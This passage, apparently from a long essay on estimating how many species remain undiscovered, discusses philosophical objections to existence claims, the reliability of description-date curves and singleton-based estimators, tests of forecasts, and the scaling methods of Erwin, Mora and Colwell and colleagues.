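Erwin called such expert guesses "non-scientific". He had a point, since other researchers can't repeat a specialist's impression the way they can repeat a trapping study. But expert judgement is hard to avoid. Even the 2026 estimate by Colwell and colleagues depends partly on one botanist's judgement of how many tree species grow in the Costa Rican conservation area.

A bigger weakness in Gaston's argument is that taxonomists tend to find and name common, widespread species first, so named species will be overrepresented in a fresh sample. Suppose there are 30 million insect species, and each of the million named ones is 30 times as likely to turn up in a sample as each unnamed one. Named species would then make up about half the species in the sample, although they are only 3 per cent of all insect species. A specialist who recognised half the species in the sample could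 easily conclude that half of all insect species had been named.

Still, the test is useful, because anyone who believes there are 30 million insect species has to explain why specialists recognise so much of what they see. Biologists can investigate the explanation that unnamed species are rare or local. However, Gaston too drew a conclusion about unseen insects from the ones specialists had seen, and he was not asking for direct evidence of every species in a total.

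### Popper, van Fraassen and the mouse in the wall

Popper regarded an isolated existence claim as unscientific if it had no limits of place or time, because no observation could refute it. By contrast, a thorough enough search could refute the claim that a particular meadow contains an unlisted beetle today. Popper's criterion was meant to separate science from non-science, not to tell people what to believe.

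He also recognised that theories can make existence claims testable. His example was element 72, now called hafnium. Chemists had searched for it in vain until the physicist Niels Bohr used his theory of the atom to predict some of its properties, which helped them find it in 1923. Statistics can similarly make claims about undiscovered species testable. A failed search would not refute the bare claim that Malaya has undiscovered butterflies, but it could count against the forecast that Corbet would find between 23 and 127 new species in two more years. If he had gone back to the same places for that long and found none, he would have had reason to reject the forecast or its assumptions.

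Even van Fraassen, a constructive empiricist who withholds belief in unobservable things such as electrons, accepts indirect evidence for observable ones. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he describes hearing scratching in the wall and little feet at midnight, and noticing that his cheese keeps disappearing. He infers that a mouse has moved in. A mouse is observable, so he sees no difference between believing that there is a mouse and believing that all observable things are as if there were one. The same reasoning lets him believe in beetles nobody has caught, but doesn't oblige him to, because he thinks rationality permits many beliefs that it does not require.

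The mouse at least took the cheese, whereas the butterflies Corbet missed left no trace in his records. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1967 paper "A Causal Theory of Knowing" could support the view that this difference matters. On Goldman's theory, a person knows a fact only if the fact and their belief are causally connected in a suitable way, and the missed butterflies did not cause anyone to believe in them.

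But Goldman allowed the causal connection between a fact and a belief to run through a common cause. If a friend says on Sunday that he intends to go into town on Monday, you can know that he will go. Monday's trip can't cause Sunday's belief, but the friend's intention causes both. Similarly, whatever makes many Malayan butterflies rare helps explain why Corbet caught some species only once and missed others. So even a causal theory of knowledge doesn't clearly require a trace of the missing species themselves.

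### A demand that no undiscovered species can meet

No one can have a specimen of an undiscovered species, because collecting one makes the species discovered. The spotted beetle, for example, stopped being undiscovered when the collector caught one on the tenth catch in the meadow. Anyone who requires a specimen before accepting claim (a), that some undiscovered species exist, would therefore reject it whether a million such species remained or none, so their rule can't help us find out which is true.

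If photographs and DNA count as discovery, they don't solve the problem. If they don't count as discovery, they can support claim (a) for fungi such as GS25, but not for species that have left no known trace.

A defender of the direct-evidence requirement might reply that people could make the same excuse for fairies, which also leave no trace. A fairer requirement would be direct evidence that things of the relevant kind have existed undetected before. Undiscovered species meet this requirement, unlike fairies, because every newly caught species had previously existed undetected. Inferring from those cases that more species remain undiscovered requires induction, but so does expecting bread to nourish us tomorrow.

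Waiting for species to be named would be even less reasonable. Mora and colleagues estimated that 86 per cent of species are undescribed, and Blaxter thinks naming them would probably take at least a thousand years of focused work.

The demand for direct evidence is more useful when applied to the observations behind a number. Applied strictly to claim (b), a minimum, it would allow only the 1,414 Costa Rican wasp species already found, not the lower bound of 2,394. But it is reasonable to ask that researchers be able to recheck the observations behind that bound, especially the singletons. They can barcode a preserved wasp again or examine it under a microscope, but a fungus known from a single DNA sequence may leave them nothing to re-examine, which makes it hard to tell a rare species from a sequencing error.

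For claim (c), an estimate of the total, direct evidence can sometimes replace part of the assumption about the species that are hardest to catch. For example, sampling the canopy can show how many insect species live only there, which ground-level traps can't do. Colwell and colleagues cite a survey of a Costa Rican rainforest in which a third of the 539 recorded ant species turned up only in canopy samples. Their own traps and caterpillar collections did not cover the canopy, so they have good reason to think they missed species there, but not to assume that the same fraction of every insect group lives only in the canopy.

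Claim (d), that a particular undiscovered species exists, does need direct evidence. The lower bound gives no reason to believe in a purple microgastrine wasp that attacks hawkmoth caterpillars, for example. That would require evidence from the wasp itself, such as a body, a clear photograph or its DNA. GS25 met this standard when it was known only from a DNA sequence found in soil, before anyone could name it.

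## Whether discovery records can be trusted as samples, and whether forecasts came true

Corbet asked what he would find if he went back to the same forests with the same nets. Nobody has sampled the whole planet that way, so people who estimate the number of species on Earth from discovery rates mostly use the record of published descriptions, which goes back to the 1750s.

This record is flawed as a sample because each species should appear in it only once. A biologist who catches a familiar butterfly doesn't describe the species again. The record therefore lacks the counts of singletons and doubletons that the Good-Toulmin formula needs. Forecasters have only the date of each description. They fit a discovery curve to those dates and extend it, assuming that discoveries become rarer in some regular way as fewer species remain unknown.

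### What sets the pace of description

Schellenberger Costa, Freiberg and Wirth (2025), in *Taxonomic description curves of major lineages are influenced by biological and societal factors*, compared the records of 47 groups from 1753 to 2017. Taxonomists needed 60 years to describe a tenth of the chordates (vertebrates and a few relatives) now known. The same share took 161 years for nematode worms and 173 for tardigrades, which are mostly less than a millimetre long. Early descriptions came fastest in groups with large bodies or many authors describing them.

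The formula allows species to have unequal chances of discovery, as Corbet's butterflies did, but each species' chance has to stay roughly the same throughout. A snail that lives beside hot springs on the ocean floor had almost no chance of being described before 1977, when people first found such springs.

The pace of species description sometimes changes for reasons unrelated to the animals or plants themselves. Schellenberger Costa and colleagues found that descriptions fell in many groups at once during both world wars. They also found a surge in 1838, when a natural history journal began to appear monthly and a large work on South African animals came out. According to *Insects of French Guiana*, taxonomists added an average of 59 insect species a year to that territory's list over 255 years, but 178 a year between 1904 and 1908. The peak came from a few books, mainly about butterflies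 and moths.

A discovery curve can also keep climbing because biologists start searching neglected regions. *Ecosystem Services, Global Diversity, and Rate of Stonefly Species Descriptions* reports that biologists described 43.6 new stonefly species a year between 1980 and 2018, with no sign of a slowdown. China alone accounted for 8.8 of those a year. Presumably Chinese streams had plenty of stoneflies before 1980 too, but fewer people were looking for them.

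The lists of known species also contain errors. Schellenberger Costa and colleagues note that one large database accepts more than 500,000 names of vascular plants, although botanists' checklists agree on about 350,000 species. Estimates of the number of known mollusc species range from 34,000 to 120,000. Synonyms, which are extra names for the same species, also distort the discovery curve. Taxonomists have had two centuries to catch duplicates among the oldest names but only a few years for the newest, so recent discovery probably looks faster than it was. Splitting one old species into several, as with the red-bellied pitta, raises the curve too.

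### The same dates, very different totals

The lowest world total that Wiens cites, about 2 million species, comes from *Predicting total global species richness* (2012) by Costello, Wilson and Houlding. They based their estimate on the rate at which species had been described and the effort taxonomists had put in. By their figures, biologists had already described about two-thirds of all species.

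Li, Yang, Wang and Wiens reached a very different conclusion in *Science Advances* in December 2025, after analysing the taxonomic histories of about 2 million species. The University of Arizona reports that biologists described more than 16,000 species a year between 2015 and 2020, including over 10,000 animals, 2,500 plants and 2,000 fungi. The highest annual count was 17,044, in 2020, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are discovering new species faster than ever, study finds*. Annual counts did not pass their early twentieth-century highs until after 2008. Anyone who fitted a levelling-off curve in 2000 would have had most of a century of lower rates to support it, but would have failed to predict the later rise.

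Li and colleagues extended the trends and projected that there might be as many as 115,000 fish species, compared with about 42,000 described, and 41,000 amphibians, compared with about 9,000. They projected that plant species might exceed half a million. Wiens thinks the number of all species could be anywhere from tens of millions to the low billions, so he apparently doesn't believe that description dates settle the total.

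Schellenberger Costa and colleagues also worked from description dates, but they predict only about 1 per cent more chordates, or roughly 750 species. Li and colleagues project that 73,000 species of fish alone remain to be described, about a hundred times as many.

Much of the difference must come from the choice of curve. Schellenberger Costa and colleagues used the rising half of a bell curve followed by a flat line, so each group's curve has to level off. They tried three curves, all of which fitted the data well, and chose the one whose totals came closest to those of earlier studies, so its agreement with those studies is not independent evidence. They say that estimating global biodiversity was not their purpose, and some of their results show why the curve is unsuitable for that. It predicts about 3 per cent more species of wasps, bees and ants, or roughly 5,000 worldwide, although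 Sharkey's team described 403 new wasp species from Costa Rica in a single paper.

Could forecasters do better by allowing for the number of people at work? Fisher, Vinson and colleagues (2018), in *The description and number of undiscovered mammal species*, used a model of this kind for mammals:

species described = taxonomists × species left × efficiency.

Efficiency here is the share of the remaining species that one taxonomist describes in a five-year period. Under the formula, a steady rate of discovery doesn't prove that plenty of species are left, because the rate stays the same if the number of remaining species halves while the number of taxonomists doubles.

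The record contains the number of descriptions and something like the number of taxonomists, but nobody has measured efficiency, and the answer depends heavily on it. Suppose that 100 taxonomists describe 200 species in one period. By a later period, the number of undescribed species has fallen by 1,000, and 200 taxonomists again describe 200. Output per person has halved. The number of species left at the start of the later period could be any of these:

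| Efficiency in the later period | Species left |
|---|---|
| Twice as high | 333 |
| Unchanged | 1,000 |
| 40 per cent lower | 5,000 |
| Half as high | No finite answer |

The mammal model assumes that efficiency never falls. *DNA barcoding and taxonomy* gives reasons to doubt this, even though tools improve. Papers have more authors than they used to, and descriptions may have become more thorough, so each species may now take more working time to describe. If so, a model that rules out falling efficiency will wrongly attribute the extra work per species to a shortage of species left to describe.

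Another weakness of the measure of effort is that it counts only taxonomists who published a description. It leaves out someone who searched for five years and found nothing, although failed searches would be the best evidence that species were running out. This also makes it hard to interpret studies such as *Protecting hidden treasures*, which finds that changes in the number of active taxonomists can explain at least half of the variation in descriptions of Brazilian plants. If botanists count as active because they described something, part of that relationship follows from the definition.

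Forecasts for a single country show how much the result depends on the model. *Trends in botanical exploration in Nigeria forecast over 1000 yet undescribed vascular plant species* fitted five models to the same record. If botanists keep describing about 20 species a year, they will add about 1,000 by 2070. Other models give estimates from 708, after allowing for the number of authors, to 2,239. The 95 per cent interval for the highest estimate is 582 to 4,537. The weighted average is 1,140.

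These are forecasts of how many species people will have named by a certain date, not of how many exist. The rate at which taxonomists describe new isopods, the crustaceans that include woodlice, has been falling for more than three decades. *Progress in the discovery of isopods* forecasts about 660 more species by 2100, which would mean that taxonomists have already described 94 per cent of those they will have named by then. The rate for amphipods, another large group of crustaceans, has held steady since the 1950s, with a record 204 species in 2012, according to *Progress in the discovery of amphipod crustaceans*. The decline for isopods may mean that few species are left to describe, or that there are fewer specialists to describe them. In the second case, the forecast could come true while thousands of species remained unnamed.

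### False singletons

Estimates based on repeat catches avoid many of these problems because they don't depend on description dates. But they rely most on the rarest records, which are also the most likely to be mistakes.

Cazzolla Gatti, Reich and colleagues (2022), in *The number of tree species on Earth*, sorted records of 64,088 tree species into 9,353 map squares, each 100 kilometres across. A version of Chao's formula that uses the numbers of species found in exactly one square and in exactly two gave an estimated total of 89,147 species.

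The researchers thought that figure was probably too high. If two botanists meet the same rare tree in different parts of a forest, they may identify it differently or use two synonyms for it. One species recorded twice then becomes two species recorded once each. The formula squares the number of singletons and divides by the number of doubletons, so the error raises the estimate both by adding two singletons and by removing a doubleton. A single such error in Corbet's table would change 118 singletons and 74 doubletons to 120 and 73, raising the minimum number of missed species from 94 to 99.

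One remedy is to ignore the recorded singletons and work out how many there should have been. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, developed a method that uses only the species seen two, three and four times. With n₂, n₃ and n₄ for those counts, the expected number of singletons is

4n₂² / (3n₃) − n₂n₃ / (2n₄).

Corbet's counts of 74, 44 and 24 give an estimate of about 98 singletons, 20 fewer than he recorded. But the formula magnifies chance differences in the three counts, and its standard error for a table of this size is about 50, so the gap is no reason to think that any of his butterflies were misidentified.

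A correction of this kind reduced the estimated number of tree species in the world from 89,147 to 73,274, without anyone re-examining the plants. The estimated number still to be discovered fell by nearly two-thirds, from about 25,000 to about 9,200.

The published margins of error don't reflect this. The 95 per cent interval for the higher total runs from 89,141 to 89,152, and the one for the lower total from 73,271 to 73,276. Even with perfect identifications, those intervals look far too narrow. The usual variance formula for Chao's estimator gives an interval at least 600 species wide for an estimate of 25,000 missed species.

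The correction doesn't always lower the total. For North America, it raised the estimate from 10,295 species to 11,131, even though this kind of misidentification adds singletons, so removing its effects should lower the estimate. The correction is a guess based on a regular pattern of counts, which rare trees may not follow. It is probably still better than trusting every singleton, and 73,274 is the more cautious figure, but the gap between the totals is a better guide to the uncertainty than either interval.

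The problem is far worse for fungi known only from DNA. In the survey that Wiens describes, researchers projected a total of 6.3 million species from the 1.1 million candidates they kept. If one in ten of the 9.5 million single-sequence candidates they set aside was real, they excluded 950,000 species, nearly as many as they kept.

Some evidence suggests that many single sequences are genuine. *Differences in Soil Fungal Communities between European Beech (Fagus sylvatica L.) Dominated Forests* found 1,655 probable species of fungi, 933 of them represented by a single sequence. Of these singletons, 62 per cent closely matched sequences in a public database, and 31 per cent had appeared more than once before the researchers cut their samples down to equal size. Singletons in either group are unlikely to be copying errors. However, a match can only confirm a fungus whose DNA someone has already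 recorded. The 38 per cent without a close match could be new species or mistakes, and this test can't distinguish between the two.

Deleting doubtful records can also bias estimates. In the microbial communities studied in *PCR Biases Distort Bacterial and Archaeal Community Structure in Pyrosequencing Datasets*, false clusters of sequences severely inflated Chao's estimate. Removing them greatly improved the estimate where all the species were equally common, but led to severe underestimates where some were much rarer than others, as they usually are in nature. Researchers may not deliberately choose whether to delete records, because one standard program for cleaning up DNA data removes singletons and another keeps them, according to *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics*.

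A second, independent record is better than any of these corrections. For fungi known from a single collection or sequence, *Singleton-based species names and fungal rarity* recommends naming a new species if several independent kinds of data support it.

### Forecasts tested on words, names and bacteria

The easiest way to test a forecasting method is to hide part of a complete dataset. Orlitsky and colleagues did this with *Hamlet*, which has 31,999 words, 4,804 of them distinct. They drew some of the words at random and used a smoothed Good-Toulmin formula to forecast how many new ones the rest would add. The forecast total, averaged over 100 trials, was accurate with only 20 per cent of the text.

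They got similar results for bacteria from the forearms of six people, where 1,221 DNA samples had yielded 182 probable species, and for a million entries drawn from a list of American surnames, which contained 100,328 different names. In all these tests the new method did better than the methods ecologists commonly use.

Forecasting from 20 per cent of the data means predicting what a further sample four times as large will contain, well beyond the doubling at which the original formula breaks down. That is impressive, but the tests were easier than forecasting from a collector's records. Drawing items at random guarantees that the hidden part resembles the visible part, which a collector can't guarantee. The surname list also left out every name with fewer than 100 bearers, so it had none of the extremely rare names that could make a forecast badly wrong.

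In a harder test, Orlitsky and colleagues used the opening stretch of *Hamlet*, rather than words drawn at random, to forecast the rest of the play, again with good results. This was harder because the vocabulary could have shifted as the plot moved on, though it was still one play by one author.

An accurate average over 100 trials also says little about how far off a single forecast might be, and a collector gets only one.

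A more natural test came in 1985, when a scholar found a poem of 429 words in an Oxford library, in a manuscript that attributed it to Shakespeare. Efron and Thisted had already counted 14,376 words that appear only once among the 884,647 in his known works. For such a short text, only the first term of the Good-Toulmin formula matters. It forecasts

14,376 × 429 / 884,647 = 6.97

words that Shakespeare had not used before, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. The poem has nine.

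This comparison is a weaker test of the formula than it seems. Thisted and Efron used it in 1987 to ask whether Shakespeare wrote the poem, and many scholars doubt that he did. The result can't confirm both the authorship and the forecast without separate evidence for one of them. The poem was also only about a two-thousandth as long as the known works, so the forecast required very little extrapolation.

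### Forecasts tested on plants and mammals

Discoveries can show that a forecast of the total number of species was too low, because the count of known species will eventually pass it, but they can never show that a forecast was too high, because the rest could still be undiscovered. Any track record will therefore contain more exposed underestimates than overestimates, even if both errors are equally common.

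Schellenberger Costa and colleagues report that estimates of the number of vascular plant species worldwide rose from about 250,000 in the 1990s to 400,000 in 2001 and about 450,000 in 2015. Botanists have now named some 354,000, so the first estimate was too low. Schellenberger Costa and colleagues say the other two "did not materialise", but those were estimates of how many species exist, so the lower count of named species doesn't show that they were wrong.

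The forecast by Schellenberger Costa and colleagues is easier to test. Using a curve based on descriptions up to 2017, they predicted that fewer than 3,500 vascular plants remained to be described. Li and colleagues counted about 2,500 new plants a year between 2015 and 2020, or about 7,500 from 2018 to 2020. More than nine-tenths of known plants are vascular, so even if half of the new names were synonyms for known species, botanists had probably described as many new vascular plants as the forecast allowed by the end of 2020, five years before it was published. Schellenberger Costa and colleagues noticed this problem themselves, since botanists register roughly 5,000 new plant names a year, though not all of them represent real species.

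For mammals, Fisher, Vinson and colleagues used descriptions up to 2010 to forecast a total of 5,860 species, give or take 68, which left 303 to describe. An earlier method, which assumed that taxonomists' efficiency rises in a straight line, gave 5,558 from the same data, with an interval of 5,556 to 5,560, which left only one to describe.

The researchers checked both methods on simulated histories in which the true number was 5,860. Their own method came closer, but its estimates tended to be too low, and both methods' intervals were so narrow that they rarely included the true number. In 2018, the year the forecast appeared, the Mammal Diversity Database, an online checklist, recognised 6,399 living species. That was 842 more than the forecast had started from, while the forecast had predicted an increase of 303. Some of the additions were newly described, and others came from splitting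 long-known species. Neither the description record nor the model separates the two, though a forecaster could fairly object that splitting is not discovery.

The forecast of 2 million species for all life has also fared badly. The stricter version of the Catalogue of Life passed that figure some time ago and held 2,250,638 species in June 2026. The forecast went wrong largely because of poor records of the species already known, rather than faster discovery. The original count in 2012 was about 1.3 million, two-thirds of the forecast total, and fourteen years of descriptions at 16,000 a year would raise it to less than 1.6 million. Most of the remaining 700,000 must be species that biologists had already named by 2012 but the original count left out, or synonyms that nobody has caught.

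### Animals at hydrothermal vents

Deep-sea hot springs provide the best case for extending a description curve. *Taxonomic efforts in deep sea hydrothermal vents are approaching total coverage*, published in November 2026, covers 588 species that live only at these springs. Its median projection is 788 species, with a range of 607 to 1,060, so taxonomists may have described about three-quarters of them.

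This record is better than most for two reasons. The water around the vents is toxic to most animals, so the habitat has a clear boundary. Exploration is also speeding up, partly because of interest in deep-sea mining, while the number of species described stays at about 12 a year. Under the mammal model's formula, we would expect this pattern if undescribed species were running out. But the time taken to describe each species has also been growing, and a shortage of taxonomists could hold the rate down too, so the pattern is not quite proof.

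The study has a check on this. It fitted curves to the years in which people first collected each species as well as to the years in which they published it. If taxonomists were merely falling behind, the two should give different answers. The results varied by region:

| Region | Result |
|---|---|
| Northern East Pacific Rise | 130 species known, at most 157 projected |
| Northern Mid-Atlantic Ridge | 74 known, at most 83 projected |
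| Indian Ocean | 42 to 408 projected, depending on the method |
| Everywhere else | 343 to 419 from collection dates, 446 to 521 from publication dates |

In the first two regions the curves agree and have nearly levelled off. In the Indian Ocean, where explorers found the first vents only in 2000, the curves have not, and the study treats its own projection there as unreliable. For the rest of the world the two ranges don't overlap. The total of 788 therefore combines estimates for two well-studied regions with estimates for a much larger, poorly known area.

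At 12 species a year, taxonomists would describe the remaining 200 in about 17 years, so the forecast can be tested fairly soon. If the total passes 1,060 and they are still describing new species, the forecast was wrong.

### Which records support a forecast

Records like Corbet's are still the most trustworthy, if the specimens can be checked and the forecast covers no more than a similar amount of further collecting in the same places. Smoothed formulas can sometimes forecast several times further, but their margins of error are unreliable. A record made up mostly of single DNA sequences can't yet support even a cautious estimate, because keeping or deleting those sequences can change the result more than everything else in the data.

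The vents suggest a stricter test for description dates, which is that the habitat should be well defined and finds should be falling or flat while the search intensifies. The East Pacific and the Mid-Atlantic pass this test, and isopods might too if someone showed that specialists were still looking as hard as before. The isopod study cites a warning that extrapolation can go badly wrong unless biologists already know at least 90 per cent of a group's species. This advice is sound but hard to follow, because biologists can't work out that percentage without knowing the total number of species.

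For all insects, or all life, *Insects of French Guiana* is right that description curves "cannot be used for estimating total species richness". When such a forecast is credible, the support usually comes from other evidence. The curve used by Schellenberger Costa and colleagues predicts that the number of known species of caddisflies, moth-like insects whose young live in water, will increase almost sixfold from 17,000. On its own, this forecast deserves little more trust than the same curve's failed forecast for plants. But it has some support from West Java, where biologists sampling caddisflies found about 80 kinds and could put a species name to only five.

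## Whether a local count can be scaled up to the whole planet

Many researchers estimate the number of species on Earth by counting the species in one place or group, then multiplying by ratios that they hope hold everywhere else. They do this because the dates when species were described can't settle the number. Each ratio is a generalisation from a sample, like those Donald Williams defended, but the sample may be one kind of tree or one nature reserve.

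### From one kind of tree to 30 million arthropods

Terry Erwin's figure of 30 million species, which Gaston disputed, began with 19 trees in Panama, all of them *Luehea seemannii*, a medium-sized evergreen. Over three seasons Erwin sprayed their crowns with an insecticidal fog and collected what fell. He found at least 955 species of beetle, not counting weevils. He added 206 weevil species based on samples from Brazil and rounded the total up to 1,200.

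In 1982 he used this number to estimate how many species of arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) there are in the world. The University of Maryland's *Measuring Biodiversity* fits the whole calculation on one lecture slide:

1. Of the 1,200 beetle species, 163 live only on this kind of tree.
2. There are about 50,000 species of tropical tree. If each has 163 beetles of its own, tropical treetops contain 8.15 million beetle species.
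3. Beetles make up 40 per cent of the arthropod species in the treetops, so the treetops contain about 20.4 million arthropod species.
4. Two-thirds of arthropod species live in the treetops and one-third on the ground, which gives 30.6 million altogether.

The first step is the weakest. Erwin had no data on how many beetles depend on a single kind of tree, so he guessed 20 per cent of the plant-eaters, 10 per cent of the fungus-eaters, and 5 per cent each of the predators and scavengers. According to BioNumbers' *Estimated number of beetle species*, which draws on a 1988 review by Robert May, the guess about plant-eaters affects his estimate most.

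If s is the share of beetles tied to one tree species, Erwin's total is

1,200 × s × 50,000 ÷ 0.4 × 1.5 = 225 million × s.

Every percentage point therefore adds 2.25 million species to the world:

| Share of beetles tied to one tree species | Arthropod species in the world |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 million |
| 2.5% | 5.6 million |
| 5% | 11.3 million |
| 13.6% (Erwin's 163 species) | 30.6 million |
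| 25% | 56.3 million |

Later fieldwork suggested that Erwin's estimate of the share of specialists was much too high. Many insects that he would have counted as specialists feed on several related trees. If the typical specialist uses five tree species instead of one, the total falls from 30.6 million to 6.1 million. A study of insects on 51 tree species in New Guinea lowered the estimate to between 4 and 6 million, and a 2010 reanalysis gave a 90 per cent interval of about 2 to 7 million.

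Correcting the third step would raise the total. A University of Hong Kong teaching page lists other figures for beetles' share of species: 7 per cent in British trees, 16 per cent in South African trees, 23 per cent in a sample from Borneo and 33 per cent in another estimate for tropical treetops. If Erwin had used the Borneo figure and changed nothing else, he would have got 53 million.

Faurby, Matthews and Silvestro (2026), in *Global Diversity Estimates Need to Acknowledge Species–Area Relationships*, point out a problem with the second step. Common trees support more insect species than rare ones. In Germany, researchers have recorded 728 insect species on willows and 499 on birches, but only 12 on holly and 9 on yew. A biologist will probably choose a fairly common tree to study, so multiplying its number of insect species by the number of tree species will give too high a total. The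 same thing happens with islands. Seven Caribbean islands have 462 species of amphibians and reptiles that each live on only one of the islands. Hispaniola has 205 of these, so multiplying its count by seven would give 1,435.

*Luehea seemannii*, a mainly Central American tree, ranks about 5,000th in abundance among the Amazon's estimated 15,000 tree species. About a third of those species have 1,000 individuals or fewer. Faurby and colleagues calculate that the average Amazonian tree species has 798 associated insect species, so using Erwin's 1,200 as the average makes the total 50 per cent too high. This figure is rough because they apply a relationship measured on German trees to the Amazon and treat Erwin's 1,200 beetle species as if they were all the insect species on the tree. With a different standard curve, the average is 1,095 and the excess only about 10 per cent.

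In a chain like Erwin's, errors multiply. Suppose each of four steps could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the typical error in the product is a factor of 2^√4, or 4. That would put Erwin's total between about 8 million and 120 million. If all four errors are in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 16.

### From phyla and genera to 8.7 million species

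Mora and colleagues avoided local counts altogether. Biologists group species into genera, genera into families, and families into orders, classes and phyla. They still describe thousands of new animal species a year, but hardly ever a new phylum. Mora and colleagues reasoned that the nearly complete upper ranks might reveal the size of the incomplete bottom one. For each kingdom except the bacteria and archaea, they took three steps:

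1. They plotted how many phyla, classes, orders, families and genera biologists had named by each year, and fitted levelling-off curves to estimate each final total.
2. They plotted the five totals against rank and fitted a curve through them.
3. They extended that curve by one rank, to species.

A hypothetical kingdom has 10 phyla, 30 classes, 120 orders, 600 families and 3,600 genera, so the totals grow by factors of 3, 4, 5 and 6. If the next factor is 7, the kingdom has 25,200 species. But a curve with one constant factor comes within about 26 per cent of all five known totals, and it predicts only about 12,700 species. Going from genera to species is the weakest step in the method, because the data stop at genera and there is no accepted theory of how the curve should continue. Faurby and colleagues report that other researchers have criticised the method for lacking a theoretical basis.

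The method does avoid much of the error that affects ordinary discovery curves, because it leaves out species names. Mora and colleagues asked taxonomists how many accepted names were probably duplicates, and the average answers were 18 per cent for species, 7 per cent for genera and 1 per cent for phyla. Leaving out the genera as well made little difference to most of the results. If biologists have yet to find many of the higher groups, as the new classes of fungi in soil DNA suggest, the method will give too low a total.

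Mora and colleagues tested the method on 18 groups whose species numbers they considered relatively well known, and the predictions matched those numbers well. But most of the "known" numbers were experts' approximations, and Mora and colleagues themselves repeat a warning that agreement among experts may be the "same guess copied again and again". The test also used a curve with a constant factor from rank to rank, so it didn't test the curve with a growing factor that produced the totals for whole kingdoms and the overall estimate of 8.7 million.

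The published standard error of 1.3 million suggests a range of roughly 6 to 11 million species. It measures how uncertain the estimate is if the method is right, but doesn't account for the possibility that the method is wrong. For plants, the method predicted 298,000 species, with a standard error of 8,200, yet botanists have now named about 354,000 vascular plants alone, which exceeds the prediction by nearly seven standard errors.

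Other predictions had already failed when they were published. The method predicted 9,680 species of bacteria, although biologists had already catalogued 10,358. Mora and colleagues explained that biologists were still finding new groups of bacteria at every rank, so the levelling-off step didn't work and the figure was only a minimum. For chromists, which include diatoms, they predicted 27,500 species with a standard error of 30,500, but they cited a survey suggesting that biologists may already have described about 140,000. These are small parts of the 8.7 million, of which animals make up 7.77 million. No comparable count has yet tested the figure for animals.

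### From Costa Rican wasps to 20 million insects

Colwell and colleagues had far more data than Erwin. Their main source was 15 Malaise traps, which are tent-like nets that funnel flying insects into a bottle of preservative. Between them the traps ran for the equivalent of 69 years in the Área de Conservación Guanacaste, the Costa Rican reserve where the microgastrine wasps came from. The calculation goes as follows:

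1. The traps yielded 1,633,855 insects with usable DNA barcodes, belonging to 53,945 species.
2. Of those species, 388 were microgastrines. Adding 15 more traps and 11,373 wasps reared from caterpillars brought the number of microgastrines to 1,414, and the statistical lower bound for the reserve was 2,394.
3. The main traps had therefore caught at most 388/2,394, or 16.2 per cent, of the reserve's microgastrine species. This is the undersampling ratio.
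4. If the traps caught the same share of all insect species, the reserve has 53,945 × 2,394/388, or about 333,000.
5. The reserve has an estimated 1,200 tree species and the world has 73,274, which is 61 times as many. If insects scale up in the same way, the world has 20.3 million insect species.

Because of the last two steps, each extra microgastrine wasp species in the reserve adds about 8,500 insect species to the world total.

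Colwell and colleagues discuss what would happen if their assumptions failed:

| Assumption | Effect on the world total if it is false, according to Colwell and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Each barcode cluster is one species | Slightly too low, because clusters tend to lump species together |
| Insects without a usable barcode add no species | Too low, because about 14 per cent of the insects analysed had none |
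| The three wasp collections cover the whole reserve | Too low, because nobody sampled the treetops or reared caterpillars that live inside leaves and stems |
| The traps suit other insects as well as they suit wasps | Too low, because they miss many beetles, bugs and grasshoppers |
| Microgastrines are typical in how many species the traps miss | Probably little effect, because 12 related subfamilies gave similar results |
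| The world has as many insect species per tree species as the reserve | If anything too low, because Canada has more |

Almost every error in the table makes the total too low. The reasoning for this is sound in the first three rows but less secure in the other three.

Colwell and colleagues tried to measure the effect of relying on one kind of trap. Researchers on Barro Colorado Island in Panama had used Malaise traps together with six other methods, including light traps and pitfall traps. Applying the Panamanian results to Costa Rica raised the species count from 53,945 to 144,898. But when Colwell and colleagues simulated doubling the Panamanian study's Malaise trapping, the figure dropped to 99,435. They decided the correction was too unstable to use.

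They still conclude that any correction would raise the total. That isn't certain, because step 4 has already multiplied the count by about six to allow for missed species, including wasps found only by rearing caterpillars. Beetles would raise the total further only if the traps caught less than 16.2 per cent of the reserve's beetle species. The traps may well have caught less than that, but nobody has measured it. For insects of which the traps catch a larger share, the sixfold correction is too large.

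The comparison with 12 other subfamilies has a similar limitation. Microgastrines ranked fifth out of 13 both for the overlap between trapped and reared species and for how complete the samples were. This shows that they are ordinary for their superfamily, but that superfamily consists entirely of parasitic wasps, so the comparison provides little evidence about flies or beetles.

Even the wasp estimate could be too high. The statistical method comes from epidemiology, where Anne Chao and colleagues used it to estimate the size of a hepatitis A outbreak at a college in Taiwan from blood tests, doctors' reports and questionnaires. If few people appear on more than one list, there are probably many who appear on none. Three-quarters of the wasp species likewise appeared in only one of the three collections. But lists can also fail to overlap because they cover different groups. If one method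 catches every species in one group of wasps and another catches every species in a second group, the lists won't overlap even though no species is missing. Colwell and colleagues say that rearing and trapping collected rather different wasps. The 403 singletons are still good evidence that many species remain uncaught, but the exact minimum depends on how well the method allows for this difference.

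### Why trees are the weakest link

The multiplication by 61 matters most and has the least evidence behind it. A similar calculation for the sea shows how much the result can depend on the group used for scaling. Mora and colleagues describe a well-studied marine region where biologists knew the number of fish, crab and other species. Scaling up by the number of fish species worldwide gave about 0.5 million marine species, while scaling up by crab species gave about 1.5 million.

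Colwell and colleagues considered eight groups. If a group's species have small ranges, its ratio of world species to local species is high, because other regions have different species. Colwell and colleagues argued that most insects in the reserve have small ranges, so they dropped every group whose typical species ranges over more than 300,000 square kilometres, about the area of Italy. This removed birds, butterflies, dragonflies and hawkmoths. Trees, mammals, amphibians and giant silk moths remained, and gave totals from 14.2 million to 20.3 million, with an average of 17.3 million.

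They call the cut-off arbitrary, and it removed groups that would mostly have lowered the total, since groups with wide ranges tend to have low ratios. Their reason for it may be right, because the four groups are large or strong-flying animals, unlike the tiny wasps and flies that fill the traps. But no one knows the world ranges of most of the insects in the traps. The main evidence for narrow ranges is that the mix of microgastrine species changes quickly from one trap to the next. The traps run from dry forest up to cloud forest and down into rainforest, so this shows that many of the wasps keep to one habitat. A wasp that lives only in dry forest could still occur in dry forests from Mexico to Panama.

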